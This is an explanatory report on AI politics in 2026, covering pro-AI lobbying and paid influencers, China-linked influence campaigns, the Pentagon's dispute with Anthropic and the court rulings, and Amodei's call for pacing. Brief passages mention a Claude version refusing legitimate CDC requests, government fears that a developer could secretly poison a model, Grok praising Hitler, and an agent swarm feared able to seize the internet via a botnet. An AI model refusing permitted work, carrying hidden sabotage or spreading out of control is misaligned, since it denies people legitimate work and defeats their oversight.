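Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched another super PAC, Leading the Future, in August 2025, and it raised more than $100 million. According to the public radio station WYSU (2026), its stated mission includes opposing any policy that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority", hold back innovation or slow the spread of AI's benefits, and opposing anyone who supports such a policy. It wants national rules for AI. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that it gave $13 million to affiliated groups in the first quarter of 2026 and still had about $51 million.

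Voters do not always learn that these advertisements are about AI. An affiliate of Leading the Future ran one for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas. According to CNN, it described him as a "Trump conservative" and referred to "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China, but did not mention AI directly. A viewer could become more worried about China without finding out what the sponsors wanted from Congress.

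Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, hired a marketing firm to recruit influencers. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), in which the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online summarizes a WIRED investigation, puts the price at about $5,000 per TikTok video. Influencers first praised American AI and later presented Chinese AI as a threat to security, privacy and jobs. A sample script warned that China might get "personal data from me and my kids" and ended with "I'm Team USA!" Some influencers did not disclose who was paying them.

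Other paid messages defended selling chips to China. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles about AI. Some articles presented selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a step towards American dominance, and others attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". The investigator inferred the payments from tracking links that ran through a website apparently used only by the marketing firm Urban Legend, which declined to comment. The links don't identify the clients, although one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI.

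Companies' positions on China usually match their business interests. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the armed forces, wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The publication Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, used a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

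### Safety advocates and chip controls

Some people who want strict regulation of AI also warn about China. Amodei has said China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the think tank RAND. Under this strategy, democracies would expand their AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. As Transformer describes the plan, authoritarian countries could then become democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a coalition with superior AI-enhanced armed forces.

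Anthropic has applied this view to its own sales. In September 2025 it announced that it would stop serving companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from China or other countries where it does not offer its models. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. But Anthropic may gain from chip controls, because they weaken its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers.

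The Biden administration introduced broad chip controls in October 2022, before Anthropic had released a product. In 2021, a national commission on AI had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, which included many industry figures. According to Transformer, WIRED traced the main work on the controls to a few officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford.

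Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks, funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had once given OpenAI $30 million and had close ties to Anthropic. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article disclosed. Although it doesn't sell chips or models, its influence deserves the same scrutiny as Meta's, because shared convictions and personal connections can also make people overlook contrary evidence.

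Belief and financial interest are sometimes hard to separate. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy to beat China and warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Soon afterwards Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He profits if people accept his argument, but he may have made those investments because he already believed it.

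### Whether the warnings are sincere and correct

Many of the people who warn about China are probably sincere. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) criticises the race narrative but finds in Altman's and Amodei's early writings "a deep conviction" that AI is a winner-take-all contest and that the main danger is an adversary winning it. Someone who believed that might well start an AI company, so the belief could have come before the financial interest. Anthropic also gave up revenue because of its China policy, and Amodei supports regulation that would bind his own company.

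The warnings also have factual support. Chinese developers are only months behind, and China's armed forces want AI for command and weapons. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users, apparently connected to China's public security system, who asked ChatGPT to propose a system for collecting "harmful" posts by "key persons". OpenAI had previously found Chinese government entities seeking help with a proposal to track the travel of people classed as high-risk and "Uyghur-related". Better AI would make such surveillance cheaper and more thorough. A Chinese lead in AI could therefore do great harm even if nobody in Beijing is racing to build superintelligence.

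A financial interest does not refute any of this. A drug company profits from the claim that its vaccine works, and the vaccine may work all the same. An interest does affect how much someone's word should count, which Bayes' rule makes precise:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the threat is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the threat is real. If a company would issue the warning whether or not the threat was real, the warning is not evidence either way, and the voter should stay at 40 percent. If a more careful speaker would issue it with probability 0.9 when the threat is real and 0.3 when it is not, the voter's odds should rise from 2 to 3 to 2 to 1, or about 67 percent. When a company offers evidence that others can check, such as test results, its motive hardly matters.

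The policy arguments are weaker than the warnings about China. China could be dangerous even if safety tests in California would not have given it the lead. To show that they would have, opponents of SB 1047 needed to estimate how long the tests would delay American models and compare that with the American lead. Relaxing copyright limits might help American developers, but OpenAI would have wanted that even without a foreign rival. Chip controls are more closely connected to the threat because they are meant to limit what China can build. But people who want to beat China disagree about them, and Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

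Werner agrees that AI is too powerful to let rivals take the lead, but thinks that talk of an existential contest makes the danger worse. If China's leaders believe that the loser faces permanent subjugation, they have reason to race, steal model weights or disrupt the production of advanced chips. She calls Altman's 2024 Washington Post article an example of securitisation, because he presented Chinese AI as a threat to "us" while calling for huge public-private investment in infrastructure that could benefit OpenAI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the AI Action Plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

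The wording of the warnings can also encourage prejudice. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) connects the rhetoric of a US–China AI arms race with anti-Chinese racial rhetoric and the idea of a "clash of civilizations". The title plays on "yellow peril", the nineteenth-century racist idea that East Asian people threatened the West. The "clash of civilizations" is the political scientist Samuel Huntington's theory that conflicts after the Cold War would mainly be between cultures. Together, these ideas present a rivalry between governments as a conflict between peoples that no change of policy could end.

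The concern about prejudice applies to some of the messages more than others. OpenAI blames a party and a system of government when it refers to "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI." In the influencers' script, it is just "China" that wants American children's data and American jobs, and listeners could easily extend that suspicion to Chinese researchers or immigrants. People can reject such language and still support chip controls. But if people fear Chinese AI partly out of prejudice, evidence about what Chinese developers do will not easily change their minds.

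### Covert operations on AI topics

People in China have also secretly tried to influence the American debate. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably based in China. The operators of the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans and asked for comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They posted these on X with links to real news stories. OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), by the think tank FDD, makes a stronger claim, describing them as operators "working on behalf of Beijing".

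The "Tech and Tariffs" campaign produced comments and cartoons criticizing American tariffs and technological dominance. Its operators told ChatGPT to draw President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably supported the Communist Party's interests but could not identify their institution.

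Neither campaign reached many people. Most of the "Tech and Tariffs" posts that OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. OpenAI placed that campaign in Category One of the Breakout Scale, the lowest of six levels, for activity that stays on one platform and does not spread further. It found no meaningful spread of the data centre campaign either. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations: "We didn't see any signs that they succeeded." OpenAI's admission that the campaigns failed is more credible because the company depends on data centres and was a target, which gave it reason to exaggerate the danger.

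In August, X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which posted about AI and energy. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) noted that X's owner, Elon Musk, relies on data centres for his AI business.

Governments also spread such messages openly through state media. In *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), the security firm Alethea counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, about four a day. Around 46 Chinese articles contrasted China's success in building computing infrastructure with American failure. Alethea's clearest examples of fabrication came from a Russian operation, which used fake versions of technology news sites to predict an earthquake and power problems at a data centre in Armenia.

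Much of the material about American data centres was true. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) found that it largely repeated American journalism, including New York Times reporting on electricity costs and thermal images from the public broadcaster PBS. He distinguishes disinformation, which is deliberately false, from malinformation, which is true but shared to cause harm. Alethea, which sells threat intelligence, warned that foreign activity could lead to "stalled permits", but told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

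Some apparently foreign campaigns may only be attempts to make money. 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti Data Center Slop With AI* describes hundreds of Facebook pages with names like "Life in Texas" that post AI-generated images against data centres. The analytics company Graphika told WIRED that the people who run such pages are often in Bangladesh and may only want advertising income. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Graphika had otherwise found one network of AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned American technology companies. It had found no organised or large-scale campaign that it could trace to a foreign actor, and concluded that Americans were leading the online debate.

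### The charge that critics serve Beijing

Some investors and officials have blamed China for American opposition to data centres. After residents of Box Elder County, Utah, protested against a planned 40,000-acre project, Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor in the project, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. He called his evidence "irrefutable", later admitted that he had "no evidence", and now faces a defamation lawsuit. One of the groups, Alliance for a Better Utah, said he had claimed that millions of dollars were coming from the Communist Party. Brumfiel checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to earlier years.

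Members of Congress soon took up the accusation. In June, *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (Axios, 2026) reported that industry groups believed China and other countries were driving a barrage of bot messages. That month Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate (Nomani, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*, 2026). In September, House Republicans urged the tax authorities to examine non-profits that they linked to China (Nomani and Mizell, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*, 2026). On 3 December, *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported another request to the Justice Department, over opposition to a $5 billion project in Maryland.

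In September, Trump wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. In a notice the same week, the Justice Department told people who further a foreign power's goals, even at demonstrations, to notify the government. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, connects the notice with Trump's statement, but the notice doesn't name any protest, so its connection with AI critics is Klippenstein's inference.

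Supporters of regulation have faced the same accusation. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, Kelly of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers like him were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. But appearing with Chinese scientists doesn't show that China influenced Sanders' position.

The charge that an American group serves Beijing implies that Chinese officials tell it what to do. This tends to be confused with three other claims: that Americans and Chinese state media make the same argument independently, that Chinese accounts repeat what Americans have already said, and that someone close to Beijing gives the group money. OpenAI and Alethea have documented plenty of repetition, but this shows only that Chinese operators found an American argument useful.

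The case for financial influence centres on Neville Roy Singham, an American technology businessman in Shanghai who funds a network of left-wing groups in the United States. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) accepts that groups in this network have begun to campaign against data centres and, with the help of many angry residents, have blocked them in one or two places. Cotton called the Chinese government the network's "ultimate paymaster" and complained that no group in it had faced charges under the law that requires foreign governments' agents to register. The lack of charges leaves the claim that Beijing directs the groups unproven, though it doesn't prove that they are independent.

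People's Daily Online makes a similar unsupported inference about the United States. Noting that the paid influencers' scripts resembled official American warnings, it called their campaign a "grassroots extension" of the government's narrative. The resemblance doesn't show that the US government directed the influencers, any more than a Chinese cartoon about electricity bills shows that the Chinese government directs American protesters.

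Opposition also grew too much for obscure accounts to plausibly explain it. Masley cites polls by the climate news outlet Heatmap in which registered voters split evenly over a data centre near them in August 2025 but opposed one by 71 to 21 percent in May 2026. Officials of both parties have backed bans on new construction. Even John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said there were "legitimate questions about data centers" while accusing Beijing of exploiting them (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Many of the people who make the charge have invested in AI. That doesn't make the charge false, but so far they have produced little evidence for it.

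### From message to belief

Scripts, advertisements and spending records show what campaigns wanted people to hear, but not whether they changed anyone's mind. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing because of AI alone. Even if Leading the Future's candidates had won every race, they might have won without its advertising. Urban Legend's 2023 terms promised influencers a fee for each tracked action, such as a click, so the firm probably knows how many people followed its links, but people also click on things they already agree with or want to mock.

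Opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 points to 61 percent in University of Pennsylvania surveys between early spring and August 2026, while the claims about China were spreading. The claims may have persuaded few people, or opposition might have grown even faster without them.

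## How the US government has treated Anthropic and its competitors

In early 2026 the American government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which restricts the use of that supplier in government work. Congress wrote the law behind the designation mainly with foreign spies and saboteurs in mind. Anthropic is an American company, and defence and intelligence agencies had used its models since 2024, but it had quarrelled with the Trump administration for a year. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI sold similar models to the Pentagon, and none of them received the label. Comparing the four companies gives some idea of how much a developer's relations with a government affect whether that government calls it dangerous.

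### A year of quarrels

Anthropic began Trump's second term in a poor position with his administration. Before the 2024 election Amodei urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris and called Trump a "feudal warlord". In January 2025 he opposed Trump's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI and called Stargate, a data centre project Trump had promoted, "chaotic". Semafor reported that Trump officials also objected to Anthropic hiring several people from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute.

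Anthropic and the Trump administration also disagreed about policy. In May 2025 Anthropic lobbied against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, which Amodei called "far too blunt an instrument" in The New York Times. The company also opposed an AI agreement with Gulf states. In September Amodei criticised Trump's approach to chip exports, in keeping with his hard line on China. Anthropic's rules against surveillance also caused friction with the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration authorities.

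In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he thought was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He stressed how much he and the administration agreed on, quoting Vice President JD Vance with approval and pointing to Anthropic's work for the Pentagon. He answered the charge by noting that SB 53, a California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

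The law's exemption for small competitors is a fair answer to part of the charge, because companies usually capture regulation by getting rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. A company that already publishes its safety plans could still gain an advantage over large competitors, since it loses little when the law makes them publish theirs. But that would be equally true of a company that sincerely believed in the rules.

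### Whether Claude is "woke"

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models' answers. According to The Wall Street Journal, officials close to Sacks looked into whether Claude was "woke AI". The order names no company, but its main example, a model that changed the race and sex of historical figures in pictures, matches a well-known failure of Google's Gemini in 2024.

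For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave each model pairs of requests for the same task from opposite political sides, such as an essay defending a Democratic policy and an essay defending the Republican alternative. Another model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful. Across 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of them, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 and Meta's Llama 4 in 66.

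Anthropic designed this test, trains Claude to do well at such tasks and used a Claude model as the judge. The result is still some evidence, since a company that rigged a test would probably not have put two competitors first. A more serious limitation is that a model could write equally good essays for both sides and still lean left when asked what it thinks. In his reply to Sacks, Amodei cited two outside studies that measured bias in other ways. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found Claude 3.5 Sonnet less biased than most other companies' main models. People in a Stanford study rated many competitors' models as more slanted than Anthropic's.

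Amodei chose studies that helped him, and all of these results are for models from 2025 or earlier. None of them suggests that Claude leaned further left than ChatGPT, which the Pentagon later used more widely. "Woke" describes the known politics of Anthropic's chief executive better than it describes Claude, and Trump later attacked the company rather than Claude's answers.

### The contract dispute

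The fullest public account of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. Before March 2026, the Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic. It had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In July 2025, it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements of the same size that summer. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

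In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow the Pentagon and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

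In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to the armed forces. Or he might treat it as essential to them and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

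Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, whether or not the work had a military purpose. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

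OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, without the contractual limits that Anthropic had wanted. Altman said the deal still reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. In a message to staff that The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He said the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported regulation and had kept to its red lines.

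### The government's case

Voters can remove the officials who direct the armed forces but not the board of a software company. The Pentagon argues that a supplier's terms of service should not be able to stop a legal operation. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are also open to interpretation, and a military that relies on Claude cannot wait for lawyers to settle what they mean. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. If they did propose this, a commander could reasonably see it as a veto.

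AI poses a difficulty that ordinary equipment such as a lorry doesn't, because a developer can build its moral views into a model by training it to refuse some requests, and nobody can fully inspect the result. At the May hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice, but the episode shows that a safeguard can get in the way of legitimate government work. Anthropic's own warnings about unpredictable models also strengthen the government's case.

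All this gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy its AI elsewhere, but to justify the supply chain risk designation, the government had to show more than inconvenience. The law defines such a risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that it had not committed sabotage and could not have done so. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change a model or switch it off once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. The two restrictions were only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Anthropic had also stated its limits openly, rather than hiding its actions as a saboteur would, and had offered to help find a replacement.

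The government's explanation changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black box model, so only the Pentagon's distrust still set Anthropic apart.

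The government also went on dealing with the company as if it were not very dangerous. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. The government might have wanted Mythos badly enough to accept some risk. Michael's attempt to finish a contract with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat is harder to explain, unless he thought accepting the clause would remove most of the danger.

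### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The rulings are easy to confuse.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court (Judge Lin) | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit (three judges) |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply chain security act |
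| Other measures in the case | Trump's ban for all agencies; Hegseth's ban for contractors | None |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspends the measures | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The March ruling was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party likely to win until the court decides the case. Lin found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and she called the punishment "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means.

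On 11 March Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the other designation during that case. The judges refused on 8 April. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during the war with Iran. They agreed to hear the case quickly but had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful.

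Lin's August ruling was final in her own court. She held that the measures were illegal retaliation and that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The only justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. He dated it 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the department's intelligence under secretary, a post Michael does not hold. Hegseth told Congress that milder measures would not work, but he did not discuss any.

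Michael's memo is the most direct evidence of motive. Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it began acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". In the order, Lin treated this as close to an admission that public criticism was one reason for the designation. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on contractors. Lin did reject one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

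A month later the D.C. Circuit reviewed much the same events and found no retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, which Rao joined. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion had harmed the company, but he did not think the advocacy had caused the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract in 2025. When Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating, and it acted against the company only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

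Katsas also thought the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. He wrote that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the law did not authorise the action, so she did not address the free speech question.

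The two courts read Hegseth's announcement differently. Lin pointed to his attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Katsas thought such language was a poor guide to whether a decision was lawful. He stressed that Hegseth had also demanded access to Claude "for every lawful purpose" and complained about a veto over military decisions.

Katsas's timeline explains well why the Pentagon acted in late February rather than earlier. It doesn't explain why the memo listed hostile press coverage as a reason, or why Trump banned Claude from agencies that have nothing to do with war. Katsas did not have to explain the wider bans, because his court was reviewing only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. The refusal may well have caused that exclusion, while anger at the public criticism made the punishment broader. But the two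 courts disagree about the designation itself, which Lin considered retaliatory under one law and Katsas considered a contractual matter under the other.

The judges didn't simply follow the party of the president who appointed them. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin, but George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson. Anthropic also had broad outside support. The Clearinghouse docket lists briefs on its side from former military leaders, 149 former judges, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. It lists one brief for the government, from a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Outside groups choose which cases to join, so the number of briefs doesn't show who is right, but the range of filers shows that the objections came from well beyond the president's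 usual opponents.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the September decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

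For now, Lin's ruling removes the ban on other agencies and contractors, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work. The BBC reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

### The June withdrawals

The government restricted Anthropic again on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed them to return on 1 July. Garekar reported that officials feared users could get around the models' cybersecurity guardrails. Their concern this time was misuse, whereas in the Pentagon dispute officials had worried that Claude would do too little.

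OpenAI faced government intervention too, and limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, but the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the two episodes amount to licensing in practice.

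The capability of their models explains the limits on Anthropic and OpenAI better than political hostility does. Models from these two companies had done best in CAISI's tests of turning known software flaws into attacks, so officials had some reason to be most careful with the companies' newest models. Political hostility is a poor explanation because the limits also applied to OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, had given millions of dollars to a pro-Trump super PAC.

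The government treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently, since it compelled Anthropic and only asked OpenAI. It may have trusted OpenAI more, or it may have found it easier to limit one unreleased model than to deal with two that customers were already using. Outsiders can't tell which, because the administration has published little about how it judges models. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

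### Contract terms, capability and hostility

The contract explains Anthropic's loss of Pentagon work fairly directly. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier, and at the February meeting he told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised its concerns. A company with excellent political connections would probably also have lost the work if it had refused the clause, although no such company is known to have refused it.

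An ideological complaint or a quarrel with the president was not enough to exclude a developer, as the treatment of Google and xAI shows. The "woke AI" order used a failure that matched Gemini's as its example, yet Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil. Musk fell out with Trump very publicly in June 2025, and in early July xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in posts on X. The Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI within a week of those posts. When Hegseth said in January 2026 that Grok would join GenAI.mil too, he also attacked "woke AI", which Semafor reported was a reference to Anthropic.

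xAI's case also shows that the Pentagon was not ranking suppliers by how predictable their models were. If unpredictability made a model a security risk, an outburst like Grok's should at least have delayed the contract. Officials could answer that they care about a supplier's loyalty more than an embarrassing chatbot, and that xAI fixed the fault. That answer is coherent, but it makes the designation a judgement about Anthropic's willingness to cooperate and not about the dangers of its technology.

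Hostility best explains the measures that went beyond the Pentagon. Housing regulators and the Treasury do not need Claude for autonomous weapons, so the contract dispute gave them no reason to drop it. Hegseth's ban on contractors could have cost Anthropic business unrelated to defence, and the government did not try to defend the ban's legal basis. The government could have dropped an unwanted supplier by ending a $200 million agreement, but Anthropic estimated that the measures together would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

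But hostility to public defiance is not quite the same as hostility to the other party. Lin found that the government had retaliated against criticism, but she did not find that it would have treated a Republican critic better. Trump's language was partisan, and Amodei's politics surely made him an easier target. Even so, a president who disliked open defiance might have attacked a conservative company in much the same way.

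Anthropic differed from its competitors in several ways: its chief executive had opposed Trump, it had lobbied against the administration's policies, it refused the clause, and it explained its refusal to the newspapers. Because Anthropic is only one case, it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed to how the government treated it. It would be much easier to tell if a developer close to the president refused the same clause, especially publicly, or if a later administration had to decide whether to keep the designation.

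It was harder for the Pentagon to answer suspicions of this kind by hinting at secret evidence, as governments often do, because it filed its entire administrative record in the California case on the public docket. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that Anthropic had planned or attempted sabotage. The record does contain Amodei's repeated warnings that Claude could make grave mistakes if the military let it select and kill targets by itself, a danger that worried the company more than it worried the government.

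## How Washington and Beijing answered the 2026 call for a slowdown

In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned about the whole AI industry instead of one contract, but the Trump administration was no easier to persuade. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday the 12th, and by the end of Monday both Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry had responded with hostility. Trump thought limits on AI would help China, while the ministry complained of fearmongering about China.

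### What Amodei asked for

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the swarm of agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

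He used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators would confirm it, not that anyone would stop building AI. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thought that spending an extra year or two studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

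The evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic could start this on its own, but some kinds of coordination with other companies would be legally difficult without government support.

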